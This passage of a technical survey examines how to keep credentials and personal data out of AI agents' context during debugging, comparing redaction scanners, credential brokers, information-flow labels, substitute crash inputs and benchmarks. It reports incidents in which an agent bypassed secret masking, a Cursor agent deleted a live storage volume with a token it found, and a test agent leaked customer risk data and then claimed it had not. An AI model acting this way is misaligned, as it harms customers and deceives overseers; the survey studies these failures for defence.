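Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of each distinct character. SecretSifter's default threshold is 3.5 bits per character. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, and log₂ 11 is about 3.46, so a password of 11 characters or fewer can't reach the threshold, however random it is. A commit hash, the harmless 40-character code that identifies a saved version of a program, typically scores about 3.7. Scanners therefore combine the score with other clues, such as a variable name that contains "password".

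A language model can use the surrounding text to classify a value. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can remove secrets without sending them to a provider (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). The model processes a text in one pass and sorts each token, a short piece of text, into one of eight sensitive categories, such as names, addresses and secrets, or into none.

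Researchers measure these tools by precision, the share of flagged values that are secrets, and recall, the share of secrets that the tool flags. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), GitHub's scanner had the best precision, 75%, but found only 6% of the secrets.

For redaction, recall matters more, because every secret the filter misses reaches the next reader. Suppose the payments agent runs `env` and a filter checks the output for its eight secrets. The last two columns below show what three measured recall rates would mean in this case, assuming the misses are independent.

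| Tool | Source | Precision | Recall | Secrets missed out of eight, on average | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | Gorijala | 89.9% | 35.9% | 5.1 | Over 99.9% |
| SecretSifter | Gorijala | 86.8% | 79.8% | 1.6 | 84% |
| Privacy Filter | de Bourcy and colleagues | 75.0% | 96.5% | 0.3 | 25% |

For Privacy Filter, the arithmetic is:

8 × (1 − 0.965) = 0.28 secrets missed

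1 − 0.965⁸ ≈ 0.25

To bring the chance of a miss below 1%, a filter would need to find about 99.9% of secrets.

The tests used different material, none of it agent output, so the rows aren't a ranking. Gorijala, who wrote SecretSifter, tested nine scanners on 198 values from one organization's web applications, and developed some of SecretSifter's rules knowing what kinds of secrets that organization used. Of these values, 37 were encrypted settings whose key was in the same web code. Only SecretSifter found any of them, and it decrypted all 37. Privacy Filter was tested on program code, and its figures count tokens, so a half-masked key counts as half found.

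A model can also check the strings that patterns flag. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a trained model separated real secrets from false alarms almost perfectly. But it classified only strings that patterns had flagged, so it couldn't find secrets the patterns had missed.

### What redaction misses

Pattern scanners miss more than ordinary passwords. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent sessions, reports that the recorder's scanner also misses database connection strings and personal data in general. In an earlier test of the recorder, reported in another paper titled *NovaFabric* (2026), the scanner missed a fake token in a log in all 10 runs. The paper attributes the miss to the test, since the token matched no real service's format, but a company's own tokens may not match one either. Looser rules mask too much. Three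 of the recorder's rules masked any run of 32 or 40 letters and digits, which would hide the commit hashes that an agent needs to work out which update caused a fault.

A scanner can miss a secret in a known format because of the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested a scanner that Mishra also wrote, using generated secrets that fit each of its rules and placing them in different kinds of code. The scanner found at least 99.7% of them in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% when the secret ended in a hyphen. Some rules required the secret to end at a word boundary, the point where a letter or digit meets some other character, and there is no such point between a hyphen and a quotation mark. This would rarely matter with real secrets. One common token format is unaffected, and the scanner would miss about one in 64 tokens in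 another.

Privacy Filter relies heavily on descriptions near the secret. In a test with artificial examples, it found 71% of secrets when a description came just before the value, 42% when the description came just after, and 36% when there was none. The output of `env` has a name before every value, which helps. A rejected password is much harder to detect when an error message repeats it without the word "password" or a similar label.

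Encoding hides secrets in a similar way. *TENET* (2026) describes a scanner for small applications that run inside Telegram. The scanner found 96.7% of the secrets in its test but missed some, including two cryptocurrency recovery phrases stored as lists of numbers instead of words.

Personal data in ordinary prose is even harder to detect, partly because much of it has no fixed form. When no nearby text described the data, Privacy Filter found 96% of private email addresses but only 21% of private street addresses. On a set of legal questions and medical consultations, it found 80% of the personal data, and fewer than half of the tokens it flagged matched the set's labels. Training it on a tenth of the available examples raised both figures to about 96%. Facts that seem harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. *SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate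 that postal code, birth date and sex together single out 86% of Americans.

Aghili and colleagues got much better results on software logs. After training on 100 examples from the system in question, their model found 99.5% of the sensitive items. But their definition of "sensitive" includes host names, port numbers and configuration details. A filter that removed all of these would have hidden the payments service's wrong database address, which the agent was trying to find.

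None of these figures covers images. A text filter can't read a screenshot of a customer record unless other software first converts the image to text, and any errors in that conversion carry over to the filter. Another option is to hide parts of the image before the agent receives it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) mentions one research system, GUIGuard, that protects sensitive pixels this way.

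### Where to redact, and what to leave in place

In the payments example, filtering a command's output as the host program collects it protects all five copies. Filtering it just before it enters the context window protects the provider's copy, but the build log may already have received the raw text. Filtering only at storage keeps the secrets out of the archive, but the provider still has them.

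Stored logs are still worth filtering, as the unredacted credentials in Cursor's stolen traces showed. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined the logs of 45 real coding sessions and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Of these strings, 208 were almost certainly copies of just five tokens, each appearing about 40 times on average. They then built a second record of the same sessions, filtering the data before it was written, and found no credentials in it, largely because the filter left out all prompts, commands and tool output by default. An investigator could not use such a record to tell which command had printed a secret, and the original logs still contained the tokens.

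Filters can also remove too much for the agent to work. Engineers had this problem before agents existed. *Privacy-Preserving Redaction of Diagnosis Data through Source Code Analysis* (2024) warns that both rule-based and learned filters can delete information needed to find a fault. Xia and Park measured the effect on agents with 200 artificial tasks and four models. With the raw text, the models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks. When a filter replaced sensitive values with generic labels, every model completed only 2.5%. When the labels also gave the type of value, the models completed 20.5% to 38.5%, but 23.5% of the planted credentials still leaked because some were split up or embedded in other text.

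Xia and Park's own system, SlotGuard, replaces each secret with a fake one in the same format and keeps a private table matching the fakes to the real secrets. The model writes commands containing the fake secret, and the software swaps in the real one on the local machine just before the command runs. With SlotGuard, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks, and none of the 852 planted credentials leaked. SlotGuard can only replace secrets it recognizes, so the leak rate in real sessions would probably be higher. A fake value can also mislead a diagnosis. For example, the model can't find a typo in the real password by looking at the fake one.

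Cursor's staff confirmed in the forum thread *Agent was able to print Runtime secret* that masking secrets in command output has a known limit, and that an agent had bypassed the masking in a user's test.

### Following a request through a credential broker

A broker avoids the problem of recognizing secrets by never giving them to the agent. For example, the payments agent could check through a broker whether the service's card-processor key still works, without receiving the key.

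1. The company has stored the key in the broker. The agent's shell holds only a placeholder, such as `{{CARD_KEY}}`, and this is all that `env` would print.

2. The agent writes a request to the card processor, with the placeholder where the key belongs.

3. The broker receives the request and compares its destination with the addresses approved for that key. If the agent had addressed the request to anyone else, the broker would not fill in the key.

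4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.

5. The card processor replies that the key is valid, and the broker passes the reply to the agent.

*Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) describes Kody, a commercial product that uses placeholders like this. Other designs don't use them. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), each agent sends its requests to a small proxy beside it, which adds the key and limits the number and size of those requests.

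Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. In two experiments, they gave a program access through the broker to a source of economic data and then to GitHub. They searched for each service's key in places the program could look, such as its environment variables and the usual credential files, and sent requests to services that repeat whatever they receive. The GitHub request worked, and they found neither key. All 16 security checks passed, but the team didn't repeat them or test what happens when an approved site redirects a request elsewhere.

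The first experiment also showed that a broker can cause faults. The request for economic data failed because the broker put the key in a header, while the data service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the request couldn't succeed until somebody corrected the broker's settings.

### What a broker leaves exposed

The card processor's reply could contain the key, for example if an error message quotes the request. A broker can search replies for the exact keys it holds, which is easier than recognizing unknown secrets, but it could miss a key that the service has encoded. It also can't search for a new secret in the reply, such as a login token the service has just issued.

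Brokers protect personal data even less. If the agent requests a customer's record from the database, the broker hides the password but still returns the customer's home address.

An agent can also misuse access without seeing a key. Dodds recounts an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor agent working in a test environment ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held live customer data, in nine seconds. PocketOS lost about three months of reservations until Railway restored them from a backup.

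Dodds argues that with Kody the agent would not have found a token in a file, which is probably right. But the token, which somebody had created to manage web addresses, allowed every operation on the account. If a broker had held it and approved requests to Railway, the deletion could still have gone through. Kenney and colleagues similarly estimate, on their own rough scale, that a broker cuts the risk of finding a key in the agent's environment from 20 to 4, but the risk from excessive permissions only from 20 to 15.

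A company can reduce that risk by limiting the agent's actions as well as its destinations. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that lets the agent make particular web requests or run particular remote commands, instead of giving it general use of a key. The company could then let the payments agent check the card processor's status but not issue refunds.

### Should agents ever hold secrets?

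Some security specialists think the model should never see secrets at all. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, an article from Auth0, which sells login systems, argues that the model should decide what to do and ordinary code should fetch the key and carry out the action. The model then can't reveal the key, however cleverly an attacker asks, because it never received it. The article allows secrets to stay on the same machine as the agent, and even in the same process, as long as they never enter the model's context window.

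This works well for an agent with a few fixed tools, such as one that sends notifications. But a coding agent with a shell can write its own commands, including `env`, so the secrets also have to be out of the shell's reach.

It is hard to keep secrets from an agent that needs them for its work. To reproduce the payments fault, the agent may have to start the service, which needs a working database password. PostgreSQL doesn't communicate through web requests, so a broker that handles only web requests can't supply the password. If the agent can start the service under its own account, it can usually read the same settings as the service. Occasionally the fault is caused by an incorrect value in the secret itself.

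Distinguishing the model from the programs it runs resolves much of this disagreement, because programs sometimes need real secrets but the model almost never does. The company could run the service under a separate account whose files and memory the agent can't read, and show the agent only filtered output. It could also give the service a temporary password for a test database, so that a leak would do less harm. For the truncated key, a program can check the length, and a person can look at the key if that isn't enough.

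### Labelling data and blocking its path

Brokers and redaction hide values. Information-flow control instead tracks where each value came from and restricts where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this for agents.

In one version of the method, each piece of data has a label that lists who may read it. When software combines two pieces, only people who could read both may read the result:

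readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the payments service writes this line to its log:

```
14:32:07 ERROR connect failed host=db01.internal password=<value>
```

Engineers and the database team may read the time, the error and the host name, but only the database team may read the password. The label for the whole line is therefore:

{engineers, database team} ∩ {database team} = {database team}

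FIDES allows data into a channel only if the data's label lists everyone who can read the channel. All the engineers can search the trace store, but the line's label doesn't list them all, so FIDES blocks the line. If each field has its own label, FIDES can let the host name through and block only the password.

Labels also spread. Once the model has read the password, the software can't determine which of the model's later sentences depend on it, so it gives them all the stricter label. The agent then couldn't even tell the engineers that the address is wrong.

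FIDES deals with this by storing restricted values in variables. The model receives the host name and, in place of the password, a variable name, so the model's own label stays the same. It can pass the variable to a login tool, which receives the real value. It can also send the variable to a separate, isolated model that returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no to whether the password contains a space. A company could decide that a single yes or no is safe to release, though many such answers together can reveal a secret, as the four-digit code showed.

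Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers try to mislead the agent with prompt injections. The task figures below are for GPT-4o, averaged over the four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
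| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, but even with FIDES the agent completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks. Some of the failures were by design, since a banking agent that has read an untrusted file shouldn't then send money. Others happened because the model used the variables badly, and a stronger model, o1, did better. Both models are now old, so the drop may be smaller today.

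The test is weaker evidence about diagnosis than about attacks. FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so the test didn't cover hiding a password from the model. By default, FIDES checks labels before the agent uses a tool, but not before the agent sends text to the model. Without a variable or an extra check, the model's provider would still receive the password.

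Shim and colleagues report a much smaller loss with their system, FlowSeal, which protects the private records of people who use a personal assistant. FlowSeal takes its labels from existing ownership data, such as who sent an email, and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the agent has read a protected record and the recipient isn't approved, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the record and returns "safe" or "blocked". That model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker can't use the conversation to manipulate it.

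In one attack, an outsider asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which made handing over private facts look like ordinary teamwork. The agent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items when its only protection was a carefully written prompt, and 0.5% with FlowSeal. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks that required no private information, against 75.9% for the best of five other defences. It did much worse when sharing private information was the right thing to do and the owner was willing to consent, delivering only 32.7% of the records, while four of the other defences delivered between 61% and 86%.

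FlowSeal's main weakness is that its checking model sometimes fails to recognize a private fact when it is reworded. The checking model also has to receive the protected records in full. If the payments company used a provider's model, it would have to send that provider the secrets it wants to keep out of the build log.

### What an agent's actions reveal

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES controls only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something. If the payments agent reads a private log and then looks up how to recover from a stolen signing key, the website's owner can guess that a key was stolen, even though the agent sent no private value.

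In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a website can learn this way. They reconstructed the main ideas in users' private questions from the pages that agents opened, with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Four existing defences, including FIDES, changed the score by less than 0.03 because there was no private text for them to block.

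Separating the agent's requests from its private task helped. Liang and colleagues had the software download a set of pages that didn't depend on the user's question, then let the agent choose among the local copies. This cut the score to 0.39. An agent that diagnoses faults could do much the same with a local copy of the manuals for the software it looks after.

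## Can a fault be reproduced without the original data?

One way to reproduce a fault is to give the agent made-up data that makes the program fail in the same way. The agent can then rerun the fault as often as it needs to without seeing a real customer's record. Redaction, brokers and labels, by contrast, leave the agent working on real data and try to hide the sensitive parts. Made-up data could help most in protecting personal data, which nobody can rotate and which brokers barely protect. It works well when a fault depends on the general form of a value, such as its length, and badly when the fault depends on the exact value or on timing.

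The idea of reproducing a fault without the original data comes from research on crash reports, the files a program sends to its developers when it fails. *Crashing Privacy* (Satvat, 2018) examined six years of reports from one web browser and found more than 20,000 session and token IDs, 600 passwords and 9,000 email addresses.

### From a crash to a harmless input

The central work is by three researchers at Microsoft. Castro, Costa and Martin (2008), in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy*, use the example of a small web server that reserves 20 characters for a web address and never checks the length. A customer requests a page whose address contains a name, a product and a card number. The address is too long, so the server crashes, and the error report that Windows XP produces contains the whole request. Their method replaces that request in four steps:

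1. The server logs its inputs as it runs. After the crash, a tool on the same machine replays them and records every instruction that the server carries out.

2. The tool treats each character of the input as an unknown and follows the unknowns through the replay. Whenever the server takes one branch rather than another because of an unknown, the tool writes down the condition that sent it that way. Here the first four characters must be "GET" and a space, and each of the next 21 can be anything except a space or a line break.

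3. A constraint solver, a program that finds values to fit a set of conditions, produces a new input. It consists of "GET", a space and a row of zero bytes, and it crashes the server in the same way.

4. The tool calculates how much the conditions reveal about the original, so that the company running the server can decide whether to send the report to the software's developer.

The tool stops the replay as early as it can, because every later branch adds a condition. In the example, extra memory checks caught the overflow before the server processed the rest of the request, so the tool could drop the conditions that processing would have added.

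### Counting what the conditions reveal

Castro and colleagues measure the loss of privacy in bits. One bit halves the number of possible inputs. If a fraction α of all possible inputs meets the conditions, then:

bits revealed = −log₂ α

Suppose a program stores a customer's age in one byte, which can hold any value from 0 to 255, and fails when the age exceeds 120. If all 256 values are equally likely, 135 of them cause the fault, so a developer who learns the condition learns:

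log₂(256 ÷ 135) ≈ 0.92 bits

Sending the age itself would reveal all 8 bits. For the web server, the conditions fix four characters completely and rule out two of the 256 values for each of the next 21:

4 × 8 + 21 × log₂(256 ÷ 254) ≈ 32.2 bits

Nearly all of that comes from "GET" and the space, which are the same in every request of this type.

The assumption that all inputs are equally likely is often wrong. If only one customer record in 1,000 has an age above 120, learning that a record is one of these reveals about 10 bits, not the 0.92 calculated under that assumption. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that rare inputs reveal more, but they chose a measure that works for any program.

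Revealing only a few bits can also be a serious disclosure. If the payments service failed only for customers with a "bankrupt" flag on their account, the failure condition would reveal a single bit of private information: whether the customer is bankrupt.

### How well it worked

Castro and colleagues tried the method on five crashes. The reports for Microsoft Word, Microsoft's SQL Server database and an image library revealed less than 2% of the original input's bits, while those for two small web servers revealed 5% and 12.2%. The Word file was a confidential product specification. A text-recovery tool extracted 28,295 words from the original but only three, all formatting terms, from the substitute. The Word report took 90 seconds to produce, and the others took 10 seconds or less.

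The results are encouraging, but the sample was small and unusual. Four of the five crashes came from known security flaws, for which the researchers could find working attacks online. The prototype also lacked the efficient input logging that the first step requires.

*Camouflage* (Clause and Orso, 2011) built on this method by loosening its conditions. Suppose a program checks whether either of two numbers is above 5, and stops after the first because it is. The original method would require the first number to be above 5, but *Camouflage* accepts any pair in which at least one is.

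In a 2009 technical report also titled *Camouflage*, Clause and Orso give an example similar to the payments service. A program recognized Discover credit cards by the prefix 650 and failed after Discover extended its range to numbers starting with 65. The tool replaced the card number that caused the failure with another that passed the same checksum and triggered the same failure.

Their published conditions make it possible to count the alternatives. The first two digits are fixed and the third has four possible values. Because of how the checksum works, six of the other digits have five possible values each. The remaining seven can be anything, except that the checksum rules out nine combinations in ten:

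4 × 5⁶ × 10⁷ ÷ 10 = 62.5 billion possible card numbers

The conditions reveal about 17 of the 53 bits needed to identify a 16-digit number. Castro and colleagues count relative to any 16 bytes, which gives 92 of 128 bits, or 72%. Most of those 92 bits come from the requirement that every character be a digit, so a high percentage can be fairly harmless.

Clause and Orso tested their method, Camouflage, on 170 inputs that made four Java programs fail. Every substitute input reproduced the original failure and took less than 10 minutes to generate. The substitutes revealed an average of 30.6% of the bits in the originals, from 2.3% to 76.5% depending on the fault. The pair inspected all 170 substitutes and found nothing they considered sensitive. A substitute for an address book, for instance, kept the commas between the fields but didn't need to keep any of the names. Camouflage revealed 30%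 fewer bits than Castro's method, though Clause and Orso had to write their own version of that method. Sixteen of the 20 faults were in a single program.

### Cleaning the memory instead

Two other systems keep the crash dump and remove private data from it. With *Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003), a developer marks the variables that hold sensitive data. The software works out where that data could spread, stores it all in a separate part of memory and erases that part from the dump. *Desensitization* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2020) keeps only what common crash-analysis tools need and sets everything else to zero. Most of what it keeps is pointers, the numbers a program uses to find things in memory.

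| System | What it removes | What it keeps | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrash | Marked variables and data derived from them | The rest of the dump | 6% slowdown when copying a file, 22% in a worst-case test |
| Castro's method | The original input | A new input that takes the same path | 0.19% of bits revealed for Word, 12.2% for one web server |
| Camouflage | The original input | A new input that meets looser conditions | 30.6% of bits revealed on average |
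| Desensitization | Everything not needed for common crash analysis | Pointers, records of memory use and traces of attacks | Removed 80.9% of non-zero bytes from full dumps and 49.0% from smaller ones |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Scrash depends on the developer marking the right variables, and it doesn't account for what someone can infer from the path the program took. If the dump shows that the program took the branch for passwords starting with a lower-case letter, anyone reading it can tell that the password starts with one, even after the password itself is erased.

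Ding and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had not seen any such system in real use. They attributed this to the work of marking variables by hand, the heavy computation needed for substitute inputs, and companies' reporting systems, which sort memory dumps rather than inputs. Their tool needs no marking and took less than 15 seconds per report on a collection of 13,390 reports. Two commercial or widely used crash-sorting services grouped the cleaned reports exactly as they had grouped the originals.

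But grouping crashes is easier than finding their cause. A cleaned dump of the payments service would probably contain the pointer to the database address but not the address itself, so the agent couldn't see the typo.

### Could agents use substitute inputs?

A substitute input would help an agent most when it doesn't know what to ask, as when the ordered questions missed the unusual character in the customer's name. If the agent had a made-up name that caused the same crash, it could shorten and change that name until the cause became clear.

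The agent must not read the real record to create a substitute, because reading it sends it to the model provider. A program on the company's own machine has to replay the fault and pass only the result to the agent.

Constraint solvers have trouble with much modern software. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) explains that a purely solver-based approach needs a model of the program's whole environment, including outside libraries and the operating system. Language models may partly overcome this limitation. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models the path a Python program had taken and asked for an input that would make the program follow it again. The best models succeeded on more than 65% of the 509 paths, which had 103 branches on average.

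This suits a privacy tool quite well, because the models were given the path but not the original input. Local software can run each proposed input and reject any that takes a different path. But the path reveals the same facts as the solver's conditions. The programs were also short solutions to coding puzzles. On real projects, the models' tests covered more of the code, but getting the tests to pass was still a bottleneck.

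Other systems combine the two approaches. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) uses a solver for numerical conditions and a language model for those that depend on meaning. *Cottontail* (2025) uses a language model to solve conditions for highly structured inputs. It reports a more than hundredfold increase in the share of its inputs accepted by the parser, the code that checks their structure. Both systems are designed to test software, not to protect data.

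Agents can also start from a written bug report. *RepGen* (2026) describes agents that write a script to reproduce a fault in machine-learning software and check that the script's behavior matches the report. Such scripts often need repair. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) sorts 435 failed attempts with two small OpenAI models by what went wrong. Using these categories to guide repairs improved 7 of the 11 tests the researchers tried.

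A simpler option for the payments agent is to skip the solver and write a script that generates fake customer records until one causes the same error. If a fraction α of random inputs causes the fault, this takes 1 ÷ α attempts on average, so the number of bits also shows how hard the search is. The age fault would take about two attempts. The web server's conditions would take about 5 billion, but only one if the agent already knows that requests begin with "GET" and makes the address long. Knowing the input format eliminates most of the search, and language models know formats well. The agent should also check that the fake record fails at the same point in the code, since two different faults can produce the same error message.

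### Where substitutes fail

The method can't hide a value if that exact value causes the fault. If the program failed only at an age of 137, just one of the 256 possible values would meet the condition, so the report would reveal all 8 bits. One of Castro's web servers crashed because a request's stated length was −800, so the substitute had to contain the same number. That length wasn't sensitive, but the method would also reveal a customer's bank balance if a balance of −800 caused the crash.

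The wrong database address in the payments service causes a different problem. The connection fails outside the service, so the conditions on the service's own path may not show which address is right. Clause and Orso warn that their method can miss checks made outside the program. A substitute containing any address might reproduce the error message, and the agent would learn less from it than it did from comparing the old and new settings.

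Faults that depend on timing are also hard to reproduce, even with the original data. Castro and colleagues cite one that recurred 60% of the time, but others need a rare coincidence. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight database incidents in a company's message-sending system. The agent could run the software with a local database, but five of the faults appeared only when many processes used the live system at once, and its first diagnosis of each of these was wrong.

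The agent mostly lacked information about the live system, such as which process was blocking which. A person had to run the agent's database queries, and by then the blockage could be gone. Pinto recommends a recorder to capture these moments and a tool to replay live conditions. The recorder could leave out most customer data, though the text of a database query may contain names. The study covers one company, and Pinto directed the agent. A cheaper open-weights model handled about 79% of the model calls, so a stronger one might have made fewer wrong guesses.

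Solving can also take too long. Castro and colleagues' solver needed less than 14 seconds for each crash, but they could not give an upper limit on the time. If the conditions involve a well-designed hash, finding a different input that produces the same hash is practically impossible.

When the tool can't translate a condition for the solver, it copies the relevant part of the original input into the substitute. It did this for calculations with floating-point numbers, the usual way for programs to store decimals. The substitute still reproduces the fault, so reproducing it doesn't show that the private data is gone. Before giving a substitute to an agent, the company should also check which parts of the original it contains.

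## How can safe diagnosis be tested?

Testers can also plant fake secrets and customer records around a fault to see how carefully an agent would treat real data. Any copy that turns up elsewhere is an exposure. Chen and colleagues did this with skills, but nobody seems to have published a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that does it for diagnosis. Most existing benchmarks measure either whether an agent can find a fault or whether it protects private information. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of security in AI-written software, also reports a lack of benchmarks for leakage under realistic development conditions.

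### Tests of fault-finding

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in working copies of online services. The services run on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many machines. The agent can read logs, measurements and settings, and it submits a written diagnosis before it repairs the fault. A language model marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the right component, and the diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass. Claude Code did best, correctly diagnosing 72.6% of the problems. The lowest score was 38.1%, for an agent called Stratus running a weaker model while unrelated minor faults came and went. All the tested models now have successors, so current agents probably do better.

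Clark and colleagues also measure repairs, time and how much text the models process, but they don't measure what the agents expose. One of the nine questions could reward exposure, because it asks whether the diagnosis includes concrete details such as a configuration value. In one problem the fault is a wrong database password, so an agent might earn that point by repeating the password, though it could pass without the point.

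Read-only Kubernetes commands made up 60% to 72% of the agents' tool calls. If diagnosis consisted of exactly these commands, its disproportion ratio would be at most about 1.7, even if it caused every leak.

The same experiment suggests that agents may be able to read less without solving many fewer problems. Stratus filters logs and measurements before passing them to the model. Using the same model as Claude Code, it both diagnosed and repaired 54.8% of the problems, compared with Claude Code's 60.7%, while processing a little over half as much text. An agent that reads less text has fewer chances to encounter a secret, although it won't necessarily encounter fewer of them.

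*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how an agent investigates. It replays recordings of 754 faults from real Kubernetes systems to each agent. For each fault, it lists the facts that an agent should establish and the queries that can establish them. The evidence score rises as the agent establishes more of these facts, and extra exploratory calls do not lower it, so an agent could open every settings file it came across and still get full marks for evidence. The extra calls do lower a separate efficiency score, but by the same amount whether they print a password or a harmless status line.

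A high evidence score can also conflict with minimal disclosure. On one of the two test systems, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without the full evidence in 33.1% of cases. Wang and colleagues checked 100 such investigations by three models and found that 73 had stopped at a telling error message without tracing its source. They count this as a weakness because nobody has confirmed what needs repair. That is reasonable, but an agent trying to limit disclosure will sometimes have a good reason to stop early.

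*SRE-Marathon* (2026), by Tian, Bai and colleagues, comes closest to penalizing exposure. Its agents look after a live service while about 60 faults arrive over an hour, often several at once. For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, a third for locating it and a third for repairing it. Attempting any of three forbidden operations, one of which is reading a protected secret, halves the score for the whole run.

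No agent attempted a forbidden operation, and the best average score was 41.3. But the penalty covers only direct attempts to get a secret. Agents can read logs, request records and the state of the system without penalty, so an agent that prints a password from a log loses no points. A second forbidden attempt also doesn't increase the penalty.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) checks more thoroughly whether a repair is safe. A repair passes only if it survives a restart, stays within the permitted scope and leaves protected data intact. These checks would catch an agent that deleted the customer table, but apparently not one that printed it. The best agent passed 64.3% of its attempts at the 20 tasks. The paper also compares 13 benchmarks, including its own, on eight properties, none of which is disclosure.

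### Tests of privacy

The most relevant privacy test comes from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three unnamed models on 12 ordinary tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own version of the tasks and ran each task 10 times per model, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the user and graded every run against specific yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the task correctly and others for handling data safely.

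Agents met every criterion in only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. They usually failed only a few criteria, but those could matter a lot. In one task, a pushy customer with a late delivery asked for confidential details about suppliers. In Singapore's runs of that task, two of the models met all the correctness criteria every time but never met all the safety criteria.

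Two of the tasks resemble a coding agent's work. In one, the agent had to copy a build configuration containing production secrets from a private repository to a public one. In Korea's runs, no model was fully safe on this task more than 10% of the time. In the other, the agent tried to debug a customer's technical problem using old support tickets, some of which contained private tokens. Agents sometimes included the customer's access tokens in an email to a colleague. This second task involves real diagnosis, but it is only one of the 12 tasks.

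Some agents also did the opposite of what they said. One agent handling a refund found that the company had marked the customer as a critical risk, and noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal this. It then sent the customer a message listing the risk level, the watchlist status and the concerns about past refunds, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. A tester who relied on the agent's report would have recorded the run as safe.

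Baek and colleagues give the full criteria for two of the tasks, and every safety criterion in both concerns something the agent sent or posted. By that standard, the payments agent could run `env` and still pass, as long as its final message left out the secrets.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the rule of minimal disclosure by testing whether web-browsing agents use sensitive information only when the task needs it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude tended to use information they didn't need, and better prompts reduced this. *AgentDAM* also found that watching an agent work gave a more realistic measure than asking a model questions about privacy. The tasks involve using websites rather than diagnosing faults, and the models are old.

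In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) gave each agent a person's private profile and a list of which facts it could share. A second model, posing as an ordinary user, tried to get a forbidden fact out of the agent over many messages, and succeeded in up to 75% of conversations. The tasks, such as checking an insurance claim, don't involve debugging, but one scoring rule would be useful for testing diagnosis too: a leak counts if the fact can be worked out, even if the agent never stated it. For example, an agent that mentions a prescription for sertraline and regular psychotherapy has revealed that the person has been diagnosed with depression. The same rule would also catch an agent that gives away a password through yes-or-no answers.

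In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent under one privacy policy across the different kinds of data store it uses. They call such a benchmark "the instrument the field most lacks". They also list six channels through which an agent can leak: its queries, the results it retrieves, its inputs to tools, its messages to other agents, its memory and its final answer.

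### A test that joins the two

One experiment came close to a joint test by accident. In Sandeep Dhuri's study *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the testing software left real API keys from four AI companies in every agent's environment. During one task, an agent listed its environment variables and printed all four keys.

A tester could do the same thing deliberately, with fake keys. The design below combines methods from several studies. It is not a published benchmark, and nobody has shown that it works as a whole. It uses the payments service as a sample task.

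1. Break a working service. The tester builds a copy of the payments service with its own database and a stand-in for the card processor, then changes the database address. Before any agent sees the task, the tester confirms that the known repair passes and that doing nothing fails, as Fu and colleagues did with their tasks.

2. Plant canary secrets and fake personal records where real ones would be. The eight secrets go into the service's settings. Others go where a broad search would find them, such as an old crash dump, and the request log holds invented customers' names and addresses. Each value appears in only one place and one run, so any copy shows where it came from. The database password should work, or a login test would give the wrong answer.

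3. Record the least revealing route to the cause. For this fault, it is the six commands that found the wrong address without printing a secret. Wang and colleagues list about three ways to establish each fact, on average. A tester could make the same kind of list and note which planted values each query would print. The route that prints the fewest becomes the standard for comparison.

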